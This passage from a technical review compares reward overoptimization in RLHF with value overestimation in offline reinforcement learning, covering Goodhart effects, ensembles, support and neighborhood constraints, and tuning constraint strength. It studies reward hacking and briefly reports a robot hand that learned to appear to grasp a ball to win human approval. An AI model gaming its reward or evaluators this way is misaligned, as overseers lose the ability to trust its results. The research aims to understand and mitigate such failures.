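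Distance is a much weaker safeguard if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true quality. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Raising the frequency of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand lifts the average error by about 2 and adds only 0.006 nats of KL divergence. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.11. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit. The scores of the two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly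 light-tailed. However, they expect real errors to depend on quality and warn that future reward sources may have heavier tails.

### A fall without any estimation error

Karwowski and colleagues studied small, fully known decision problems: grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated problems of up to 512 states. They drew a true reward and another reward at random and blended them to make proxies at different distances from the true one. They computed the policy for each proxy by *value iteration*, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle, rather than learning it from samples. A bonus for random behavior kept the policy from fully optimizing the proxy, and they raised the *optimization pressure* by shrinking the bonus.

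The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how the problems and rewards were sampled, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens with rewards that people design. The computation used the correct dynamics and only the reward was wrong, so errors in value estimates cannot explain the falls.

Their explanation is geometric. A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward, so each reward function defines one direction of steepest improvement. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid with flat sides.

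In a hypothetical room, true reward increases toward the north and the proxy increases in the direction 60 degrees east of north. A walker who follows the proxy from the middle of the room moves half a meter north for every meter walked, until reaching a wall that runs 20 degrees south of east. The best way to keep raising the proxy is then to follow the wall. Each meter still raises the proxy by 0.64 but takes the walker 0.34 meters south.

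Early on, any proxy within 90 degrees of the true reward leads to improvement. Each new wall changes the direction of travel, and the new direction can lower the true reward. This explains why the paper found that the true reward falls less often when the proxy is closer to it, and more often with more optimization.

The picture also gives a stopping rule. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, the learner should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the proxy's steepest possible gain. In the room, θ is 60° and sin θ is 0.87. The walker gains 1 per meter at first and 0.64 along the wall, so under the rule it stops at the wall. The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment.

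The rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. It guards against every reward within an angle θ of the proxy, including ones that would have kept rising. If the true reward had pointed 60 degrees to the other side of the proxy, following the wall would have been almost ideal. Someone using the rule also needs to know θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if their guess is too small.

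### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

Several reward models may disagree where any one of them is unreliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

- the average score
- the lowest score
- the average minus a multiple λ of the variance among the five

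Suppose one response gets scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 4.5, and another gets 2.3 from all five. The first response has the higher average, 2.5 to 2.3, because of a single outlier. The second has the higher minimum, 2.3 to 1.9, and the higher score under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, 2.3 to 2.0.

The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, using open models. In some runs, the researchers deliberately mislabeled 25% of the comparisons, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. The two pessimistic scores showed no overoptimization in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples. All three ensembles improved the final gold score, by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it, though the plain average still overoptimized on noisy labels.

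PPO was harder to control. The pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization, but Coste and colleagues eliminated it only after adding a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy improved much less. Combining pessimistic scores with a small penalty therefore let the policy move farther from its starting point before the gold score fell. The gains persisted with larger proxy reward models and more data, so ensembles were not just a substitute for either.

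Five models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurate a reward model is outside its training data. It defined the behavior policy as the distribution of next tokens in the reward model's training responses, and called a response unsupported if it contained a token that this policy would never choose. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

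Their remedy, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), applies a support constraint to language models. The reward model has an extra output that predicts the next token in its own training data. When the policy picks an unsupported token, the value target is the lowest possible value, r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the smallest reward; other tokens keep the ordinary target. In theory this leaves the ranking of supported tokens unchanged, whereas an ensemble penalty or a KL penalty also affects responses that the reward model judges accurately.

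Dai and colleagues tested BSPO with three proxy reward models, a gold model of 8 billion parameters and a policy of 7 billion. BSPO's gold score rose throughout training and ended highest, while most of the other methods, including both pessimistic ensembles, overoptimized. BSPO's policy could also move farther from the initial policy without harm than any KL penalty allowed. In BRAC's tests on simulated robots, matching support rather than the full distribution had brought no clear benefit. The distinction matters more here, perhaps because a text can usually continue with many acceptable next words.

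Thin data coverage can cause overoptimization even with only three possible responses. In an example from *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024), response 1 has a true reward of 1 and the other two have a true reward of 0. The data compare responses 1 and 2 a thousand times but responses 1 and 3 only once. Response 3 is preferred in that one comparison with probability 0.27. If it is, standard training pushes its estimated reward infinitely far above that of response 1, because a wider gap always fits the single comparison better. A policy optimized against this learned reward always produces response 3 and gets a true reward of 0.

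Zhu and colleagues' method replaces each recorded win-or-loss label with a blend of that label and the reward model's own prediction, and updates the blend after each pass over the data. The model learns from pairs that appear often and learns little from those that appear rarely. Zhu and colleagues present this as an alternative to the lower confidence bounds used in pessimistic offline RL algorithms.

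Another approach retrains the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as a mismatch between the responses people compared, which came from the initial policy, and those the current policy produces. The method periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to comparisons of responses that the policy has become more likely to produce. It beat standard methods on summarization and chat tasks without new labels. Like reweighting in offline RL, it cannot help with responses that nobody compared.

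### The analogy, part by part

The two problems line up as follows.

| Part | Offline RL | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| True objective | Return in the real task | What people actually want |
| Proxy | Critic's estimated return | Reward model's score |
| Data behind the proxy | Recorded transitions | Comparisons of responses |
| Optimizer | Actor's gradient, or best of n | PPO, or best of n |
| Starting policy | Behavior policy | Language model before RLHF |
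| Distance | KL, squared error, MMD or support | Usually KL |
| Correction from outside | New experience | New comparisons |

Kwa and colleagues describe the purpose of the KL constraint in nearly the same terms for off-policy RL and RLHF. It keeps the policy where estimates of each action's advantage are reliable in the former, and where the reward model is reliable in the latter.

New comparisons help a reward model much as new experience helps a critic. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model k times during optimization. They assume, without testing it, that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. The final gold score at distance d then rises by βd ln k, which is 1.39βd for four rounds. Fresh labels do not change the loss from regressional Goodhart, which is part of α.

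### Where the analogy breaks down

Offline RL usually starts from correct rewards. If a can landed in the bin, the dataset records a 1, as the designer intended. The critic makes errors in estimating long-term return, because it must predict what would happen after actions that the data barely cover. Data that include those actions correct these errors, as in the bound of Kumar and colleagues, where the learner's loss shrinks as the number of transitions grows.

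Better coverage fixes only part of a reward model's error. More comparisons would fix Zhu and colleagues' three-response example, where the labels are right on average, but they would not help if the labels measured the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The human judges preferred what looked like a grasp, so more of their judgments would have reinforced this behavior. An experiment with a gold model cannot show this kind of failure, because the gold model is correct by definition.

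The distinction isn't absolute, because an offline learner's reward can also be a proxy. Huang and colleagues, for example, gave every expert transition a reward of 1 to steer the learner back to familiar situations. A critic trained on that reward could be perfectly accurate and still favor the wrong behavior, as in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments.

A reward model that scores a finished response once also does no bootstrapping, so a score that is 0.1 too high stays 0.1 too high. In a critic, the same bias at every backup can grow to 9.9. PPO trains a value network that bootstraps from token to token, but it uses responses the current policy has just produced, so new samples keep correcting the network. Kwa and colleagues accordingly assume that the advantages in RLHF are accurate and that the error is in the reward. This difference in how errors grow may be why overoptimization of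 reward models follows smooth curves that a simple formula can fit, while offline critics sometimes diverge.

The two settings also differ in what information is missing. Developers of a language model can generate as many responses as they like, and they always know the result of appending a token, but they can't easily find out how good each response is. An offline robot learner has a trustworthy reward for every recorded step but cannot find out where a new action leads.

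In offline RL, the behavior policy produced the critic's training data, so distance from that policy is a reasonable guide to where the critic is reliable, though the learner often has to estimate the policy with a clone. A language model's starting policy is available exactly, and its probabilities are easy to compute. But the comparisons used to train the reward model may come from other models, so staying near the starting policy does not guarantee staying near the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues blame this mismatch for the KL penalty's failure at distances where BSPO still worked.

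## How tightly the policy must be held to the data: experiments on constraint strength

A penalty for deviating from the data limits the harm from the critic's errors, but it also keeps the policy from using the critic's accurate estimates. The best penalty strength depends on how quickly the critic's errors grow with distance from the recorded actions.

Suppose that in some state a policy can depart from the recorded action by a distance δ. The critic was trained only on the recorded action and extrapolates linearly, so its estimate of the value rises by 2 per unit of δ. The true gain is 2δ − 5δ². TD3+BC trains the policy to maximize 2λδ − δ², which is largest at δ = λ. A larger λ gives the critic more weight and so loosens the constraint.

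| λ | Departure δ | Gain the critic predicts | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.60 |

The best setting is λ = 0.2. Halving it loses a quarter of the gain, and doubling it loses all of the gain. The critic's prediction keeps rising throughout, so the learner cannot use it to find the best setting.

### Overestimates and missed opportunities

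Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, separated the two ways of losing. Write J(π) for a policy's true return and Ĵ(π) for the learner's estimate of it. If the learner picks the policy with the highest estimate, it falls short of the best policy π* by at most

min over π of [J(π*) − Ĵ(π)] + max over π of [Ĵ(π) − J(π)].

The first part is small if at least one good policy gets a high enough estimate. The second is the largest overestimate of any policy, however absurd. A learner with no penalty therefore needs data that are informative about every policy it could choose.

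In the example, suppose δ can be as large as 1. Without a penalty, the learner chooses δ = 1 and gets −3 instead of the best possible 0.20, a loss of 3.2, which equals the bound. Subtracting 5δ² from the critic's estimate removes the overestimate, and the learner chooses δ = 0.2. This is the same as setting λ = 0.2, because dividing the objective by λ gives 2δ − δ²/λ. Subtracting 10δ², or setting λ = 0.1, also prevents overestimates, but it makes the critic underestimate the value of good departures. The bound is then 0.10, and the actual loss is 0.05.

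Buckman and colleagues take a pessimistic approach, choosing the policy that performs best in the worst case consistent with the data. They compare penalties based on the uncertainty of each estimate with penalties based on distance from the behavior policy, and find that the uncertainty penalties have better guarantees. Distance is easier to measure, however, because neural networks rarely give reliable uncertainty estimates.

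Distance from the recorded action does not reflect how much data lies around it. Suppose that in a second state the data surround the recorded action, so that the true gain is 2δ − 0.5δ², and δ can again go up to 1. The largest possible gain is 0.20 in the first state and 1.50 in the second. The best single λ for both states is 0.36, which yields gains of 0.07 and 0.66, less than half the maximum in each.

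Pessimism about values can go wrong in the same way. In *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a penalty on unfamiliar actions cannot always distinguish an unreliable estimate from a good action that is rare in the data. The penalty can also affect the estimates for neighboring actions, because one network estimates them all. Their method instead adds η[Q_β(s,a) − Q(s,a)] to the critic's target, where Q_β is the estimated value under the behavior policy. If the ordinary target is 0.40 and Q_β is 0.30, then with η = 0.5 the estimate settles at 0.37. The added term raises estimates that are below Q_β.

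### What to stay close to when most of the data are bad

The form of a constraint matters most when good actions are rare. Suppose an operator makes the right move 1% of the time. A policy that always makes it has a KL divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the operator, compared with 0.69 nats if the operator had made it half the time. A density constraint that caps this divergence at 1 nat would let the policy make the right move at most 36% of the time with the 1% operator, but every time with the 50% operator.

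Mao and colleagues prove a general version. A policy whose KL divergence from the behavior policy is at most 2ε can beat that policy's return by no more than 2R√ε/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward per step. They conclude that a density constraint makes the learner's performance depend on the overall quality of the data. This is true for the operator above, but the bound is too loose to establish it at ordinary constraint strengths. With γ = 0.99 and a KL limit of 1 nat, it allows a gain of about 14,000R, although no policy's return can exceed 100R.

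A support constraint would let the policy choose a rare good action every time, but applying it requires a model of the behavior policy that can distinguish an action with a probability of 1% from one that never occurs. Sample constraints need no such model, but they restrict the policy to recorded actions, which works poorly if none of those is good.

Mao and colleagues propose a *neighborhood constraint*, which permits any action within a certain distance of a recorded one. BCQ's perturbation network also allows small changes, but to generated actions and with the same limit everywhere. In the new constraint the radius around a recorded action is

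ε · exp(−αA(s,a)),

so with α = 1 an action whose advantage is −1 gets a radius of 2.7ε and one whose advantage is +1 gets 0.37ε. The reasoning is that expert actions cluster tightly and need little room, while near a bad action there may be something better.

They also prove that, with enough samples, the neighborhoods together approximate the behavior policy's support to within ε. The number of samples required grows as (2/ε)ᵈ for actions with d components. For the robot arm's seven-number actions and ε = 0.1, this factor is 1.28 billion. The theorem requires that many recorded actions in a single state, but datasets with continuous states usually contain only one. In practice the method, like IQL, relies on its networks to generalize between similar states.

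The algorithm, adaptive neighborhood-constrained Q-learning (ANQ), trains an extra network to change each recorded action in a way that raises the critic's estimate. The training objective penalizes the size of the change, more heavily where the recorded action was good. An expectile, as in IQL, then approximates the best value among the changed actions. Finally, the policy learns by weighted regression toward the changed actions, so it can choose actions that are not in the data.

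The table gives average D4RL scores from Mao and colleagues' comparison. The random and expert scores are each averaged over three robots, the locomotion scores over all fifteen datasets, and the ant maze scores over six mazes. SPOT, a method from 2022, uses a VAE to estimate how probable an action is under the behavior policy and penalizes improbable actions.

| Constraint | Method | Random | Expert | All locomotion | Ant mazes |
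|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | TD3+BC | 7.0 | 104.9 | 67.5 | 20.0 |
| Density | CQL | 10.2 | 100.4 | 67.3 | 36.3 |
| Sample | IQL | 8.8 | 104.8 | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| Support | BCQ | 5.0 | 101.7 | 64.5 | 23.8 |
| Support | SPOT | 17.1 | 105.2 | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| Neighborhood | ANQ | 22.4 | 106.4 | 79.6 | 73.6 |

On expert data, all six methods score within six points of each other. On random data, SPOT and ANQ score about two to four times as much as the others, as expected if density and sample constraints suffer most from bad data. But BCQ and SPOT share a constraint type and differ by 36 points in the ant mazes, so the type explains only part of a method's score. ReBRAC, which uses the same kind of penalty as TD3+BC, averaged 76.8 in the ant mazes in Tarasov and colleagues' published scores, slightly above ANQ.

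In two further tests, Mao and colleagues mixed random and expert data in varying proportions, then deleted part of the maze data. ANQ's lead over the other types grew as the share of expert data shrank and as the data became scarcer. Their results for constraint strength follow the same pattern as the opening example. As they lowered the penalty for moving away from recorded actions, the critic's values rose, and in some runs diverged, while performance rose at first and then fell.

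### One dial for several constraints

Han and colleagues show that several constraint types are settings of one number. Write k for this number and α for a temperature. In each state the ideal policy gives an action a probability proportional to

exp(Q(s,a)/α) · π_β(a|s)ᵏ.

At k = 1 this is the solution to the KL-penalized objective. At k = 0 the operator's frequencies drop out, and only the values matter among the actions the operator might take. As k grows, the operator's habits outweigh the values. For the gripper above the can, with values of 0.30 for closing and 0.40 for going lower, and α = 0.05, the policy goes lower first this often:

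| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes lower first | 88% | 45% | 8% | 0.1% |

The operator went lower first 10% of the time, so at k = 2 the policy already follows the operator's usual choice more consistently than the operator did. Han and colleagues call this end of the range "weighted behavior cloning". Plain cloning would still go lower first 10% of the time.

The policy learns by regression on recorded actions, with weights

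exp(A(s,a)/α) · π_β(a|s)ᵏ⁻¹.

At k = 0, the weight of an action is divided by its estimated frequency, which cancels the effect of good actions being rare. If the clone of the behavior policy gives a 1% action a probability of 0.1%, the weight is ten times too large. Han and colleagues compared Gaussian and VAE models of the behavior policy. The two models did about equally well on most of nine locomotion datasets, but the VAE did clearly worse on two Walker2d datasets, where it gave too much probability to actions the researchers had deliberately perturbed.

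Their algorithm, ACPO, adjusts k during training. It raises k when the average probability of the policy's actions under the clone falls below a chosen floor, and lowers k otherwise. In most runs k rose early, when the critic was least accurate, then gradually declined without a schedule like DAPG's. ACPO did better than versions with a fixed k on all six datasets the researchers plotted. Someone still has to choose the floor, but it may be easier to transfer than a fixed k.

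### The ceiling that cloning targets impose

Even with a perfect critic, a fixed cloning term keeps the policy from settling on the best action unless the recorded action was already the best or the weight on the critic is infinite. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for squared-error penalties and extends it to KL penalties and weighted cloning. At the best action the critic's gradient is zero, but the cloning term still pulls the policy toward the recorded action.

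The paper tests this with a one-step task in which an action is a pair of numbers, the reward is −(a₁² + a₂²), and the recorded actions cluster around (2, 2). Every version of cloning tested stopped between the data and the best action, (0, 0), although weighted cloning came closer to the best action. With squared-error cloning, each component maximizes −λa² − (a − 2)², where λ is the weight on reward, so it stops at a = 2/(1 + λ), which is 1.0 at λ = 1 and 0.2 at λ = 9.

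The proposed remedy, proximal action replacement (PAR), changes the cloning target. For each transition the program takes the action of a slowly updated copy of the actor and compares it with the recorded action. It clones whichever lies more nearly in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises. It also multiplies the loss on a replaced target by

w = exp(−|Q(s,â) − V(s)| / (τσ(s))),

where â is the copy's action, V(s) and σ(s) are the average and spread of the critic's values for recorded actions, and τ is a setting. If the copy's action scores 0.40 in a state where V is 0.31 and σ is 0.09, then with τ = 1 the weight is 0.37. The copy trails close behind the actor, so replacement probably works mainly by removing the pull toward bad recorded actions.

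| Dataset | TD3+BC | with PAR | IQL | with PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 90.7 | 95.1 | 86.7 | 93.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 98.0 | 111.6 | 91.5 | 108.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 110.1 | 111.7 | 109.6 | 111.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 48.3 | 49.5 | 47.4 | 48.3 |

These gains do not closely match the theorem. If bad cloning targets set a ceiling on performance, that ceiling should be lowest on HalfCheetah's medium data, which contain no expert actions, yet PAR added only about one point there. It added most on Hopper, where half the data come from an expert. Perhaps the medium data gave the critic too little evidence about better actions, so removing the ceiling would not improve the policy. The replacement rule also relies on the critic's gradient, so an error in the gradient can remove the cloning term where the policy needs it.

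### Letting the strength adapt

Most published offline methods tune their constraint for each dataset. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASPC, a method meant to avoid this tuning. ASPC starts from TD3+BC, in which a constant of 2.5 sets the weight of the critic's value relative to the cloning term, and adjusts that constant during training.

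On every tenth actor update, the program takes one training step with the current constant and evaluates a second loss on the updated actor. It then differentiates back through the step and adjusts the constant to reduce that loss. The second loss is the TD3+BC objective plus two terms, one discouraging sudden changes in the policy's average Q-value and the other discouraging sudden changes in its distance from the data. Performance was worst with neither term. The Q-value term alone was enough for locomotion and the simulated hand, and the distance term alone was enough for the ant mazes. Tasks in which a ball moves through a maze needed both.

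Tan and colleagues tested one configuration of ASPC on 39 D4RL datasets with four random seeds. To find out whether the adjustment itself mattered, they also ran three versions of TD3+BC, with the constant fixed at 2.5, fixed at the value ASPC finally reached on the same dataset, or moved steadily from 2.5 to that value. All four versions used the same critic, with three layers and layer normalization.

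| Constant | Locomotion (18 datasets) | Ball mazes (3) | Ant mazes (6) | Hand (12) | All 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 | 70.3 | 61.9 | 28.7 | 49.9 | 57.0 |
| Fixed at ASPC's final value | 79.3 | 133.2 | 64.1 | 49.1 | 71.8 |
| Steady change | 77.0 | 103.3 | 56.3 | 47.6 | 66.7 |
| ASPC | 82.1 | 147.2 | 74.5 | 55.7 | 77.9 |

The abstract of the conference version (ICLR 2026) gives an average improvement of 35% over the baseline, and the scores in the table work out to 36.6%. About two thirds of the gain comes from the nine maze datasets, where a constant of 2.5 is a poor choice. Seven tenths of the gain remains when the constant is held at ASPC's final value.

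Tan and colleagues conclude that the constraint strength has to change during training because even a good fixed value is not enough. Their comparison does not quite establish this, since the value at which ASPC ends may not be the best fixed value. A search over fixed values with the same critic would have been a harder test. Earlier tests of BRAC by Wu and colleagues slightly favored a fixed strength.

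ASPC's constant settled near 0.1 on the hand tasks, whose expert data are narrow, and rose above 10 in both kinds of maze. The right strength thus varied at least a hundredfold between tasks, which explains why a single setting did so badly. Within locomotion, the constant rose from expert to medium to medium-replay data.

ReBRAC, tuned separately for each dataset, is a stronger baseline than plain TD3+BC. ASPC has a higher overall average than ReBRAC, but its lead comes from the three ball mazes, where it scored 147.2 to ReBRAC's 96.7. On the other 36 datasets, ReBRAC is ahead by about one point on average. ASPC comes close to ReBRAC without per-dataset tuning, which may matter more than a narrow win to someone without a simulator.

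On ten ant-maze tasks from OGBench, ASPC's success rate averaged 68.4%, compared with 53.5% for ReBRAC and 20.6% for TD3+BC. Most of the gain was in the giant maze. Adding ASPC's adjustment to other methods helped less. On nine locomotion datasets, it improved CQL by 7.8%, Diffusion-QL (which uses a diffusion model as its policy) by 2.6% and IQL by 2.5%. IQL's critic doesn't depend on the policy, so loosening the constraint on the policy changes less.

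### Large ensembles instead of a behavior penalty

Buckman and colleagues' analysis suggests penalizing uncertainty directly, without reference to the behavior policy. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) does this with a small change to SAC. Standard SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. The paper's SAC-N trains N critics, uses the lowest estimate, and adds no penalty for leaving the data.

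When the actor is trained on the lowest of N critics' estimates, N acts as a constraint strength. If the estimates for an action are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the lowest is on average 0.56σ below the mean for N = 2, 1.54σ for N = 10 and 3.04σ for N = 500. Suppose the estimates have mean 0.30 and σ = 0.01 for a familiar action, and mean 0.40 and σ = 0.10 for an unfamiliar one. With two critics, the lowest estimates average 0.29 and 0.34, so the actor prefers the unfamiliar action. With ten, they average 0.28 and 0.25, so it prefers the familiar one. An unfamiliar action would keep its high value if the critics agreed on it.

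SAC-N beat the methods of the time on many D4RL tasks, but it needed up to 500 critics on Hopper. An and colleagues found that the value estimates of critics trained on the same data tend to rise in the same direction, even beyond the data, and taking the minimum doesn't prevent overestimation there. Their second method, EDAC, adds a term that makes the critics' gradients at recorded actions point in different directions. EDAC needed as few as a tenth as many critics, or 50 on Hopper.

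A behavior penalty is therefore not strictly necessary on these tasks, but the results do not transfer everywhere. Han and colleagues list scores on NeoRL2, whose seven tasks simulate problems in industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, with delays and limited data.

| Task | Recorded data | Cloning | TD3+BC | EDAC | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 69.3 | 68.6 | 82.0 | 72.9 | 95.2 |
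| Simulated blood sugar | 73.9 | 75.1 | 74.2 | 8.1 | 94.9 |
| Rocket recovery | 75.3 | 72.8 | 79.7 | 65.7 | 84.6 |
| Hopper with random friction | 28.7 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| DMSD | 56.6 | 65.1 | 60.0 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Fusion | 48.8 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 61.8 |
| HalfCheetah with safety limits | 73.6 | 70.2 | 68.6 | 53.1 | 67.1 |
| Total | 426.2 | 435.0 | 448.6 | 371.2 | 512.2 |

EDAC beat cloning on four of the seven tasks but finished well below it overall, mainly because it did very badly on the blood sugar task. Disagreement among critics depends on what the networks happen to learn, and critics can agree on a wrong estimate. TD3+BC, which includes a cloning term, was never more than 5.1 points behind cloning on any task.

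Layer normalization limits the critic's errors with less computation than an ensemble, but it has not replaced the behavior penalty in offline training: ReBRAC scored poorly without its actor penalty. Normalizing the critic allows a looser constraint. When Tan and colleagues ran ASPC with TD3+BC's original critic, which has two layers and no normalization, the Q-values became unstable and some runs failed completely as the constant changed.

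### Training on the wrong rewards

If the constraint accounts for much of a learner's performance, the learner should do fairly well even when its rewards are wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they replaced the true rewards in benchmark datasets with wrong ones, such as zeros or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On many datasets, offline methods still learned policies that performed well and behaved safely. Online reinforcement learning, by contrast, is known to be sensitive to the reward.

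With BRAC's value penalty, a critic can be useful even without rewards. When r = 0, the value of an action is −α times the discounted sum of the policy's future divergences from the data. Suppose one route keeps the policy 0.1 nats from the operator for 100 steps. Another does so for 10 steps and then reaches unfamiliar states, where the policy is 2 nats away for the remaining 90. At α = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, their values are −0.32 and −5.43. The critic therefore rates the route that stays in familiar states much higher, although neither earns any reward. If the penalty were only in the actor's objective, the critic would be zero everywhere and the method would reduce to cloning.

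Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct and prove that it follows from pessimism when the data are suitably biased. On Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so long recorded episodes come from good hopping. A learner that tries to stay within the data for as long as possible therefore has to hop well, and the way the data were collected provides the information that was supposed to come from the rewards.

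The effect depends on this bias. In robomimic's paired can dataset, successes and deliberate failures are equally represented, so training with zero rewards does not favor success.

Li and colleagues argue that researchers should take the survival instinct into account when they interpret benchmark results. A high score alone does not show that a method learned from the rewards. Running the same method on the same data with the rewards set to zero would give a baseline, and only the improvement over it is clear evidence of reward learning. Cloning, which uses no rewards, gives a similar baseline with less compute. On NeoRL2 it averages 62 points per task, while ACPO, the best method in the table, averages 73.

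Someone who cannot write down a good reward may still get good behavior by choosing the data carefully. The risk is that a designer may not notice a mistaken reward, because the trained policy looks fine as long as it stays near the data.

### Choosing a strength without trying it out

The usual way to set a constraint strength is to train a policy at each of several values, run all of them in the simulator and keep the best. That requires the interaction that offline reinforcement learning is supposed to avoid. The reported scores for BRAC, EMaQ and most later methods were chosen this way. Tan and colleagues show that ReBRAC and A2PR, an adaptive method from 2024, lost much of their performance on many datasets when each method had to use the same setting for every dataset.

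The critic's own estimate cannot be used to choose λ, since in the opening example it is highest at the harmful λ = 0.6. The trend in that estimate during training helped Kumar and colleagues tune CQL, but it did not measure how good a policy was. In the robomimic study, the loss on held-out demonstrations was a poor guide to how well cloned policies performed.

A more direct method is *fitted Q evaluation*. After training a policy, the program freezes it and trains a new critic on the dataset with the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)). The new critic's average value over starting states estimates the policy's return. Because the policy is frozen, training cannot push it toward actions this critic overestimates. The estimate still relies on the critic's values for actions the data may not contain, so it is least reliable for loosely constrained policies, which most need checking.

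Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well hyperparameters can be selected from logged data alone. They found that offline algorithms were not robust to their hyperparameters, so selection matters. Its success depended heavily on the learning algorithm and on how the evaluator estimated values. With both chosen carefully, they could rank policies reliably enough to pick one close to the best in the set. But the algorithm and evaluator must also be chosen, and someone facing a new task has to base that choice on tasks where rollouts were possible.

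Many real projects allow a few trials, which help but can easily favor the wrong policy. If two policies succeed 50% and 60% of the time and each gets ten attempts, picking the one with more successes selects the worse policy about one time in three. With a hundred attempts each, this happens about one time in thirteen. Comparing ten constraint strengths at a hundred attempts each would take a thousand robot runs.

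*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) proposed reporting each algorithm's expected best score for each number of policies the user can try. Across tasks from robotics, finance and energy management, the ranking of algorithms changed with this number. When the user could try only a few policies, behavior cloning was often the better choice. It has no constraint strength to set, whereas an offline method with a badly chosen strength can perform worse than the data it learned from.
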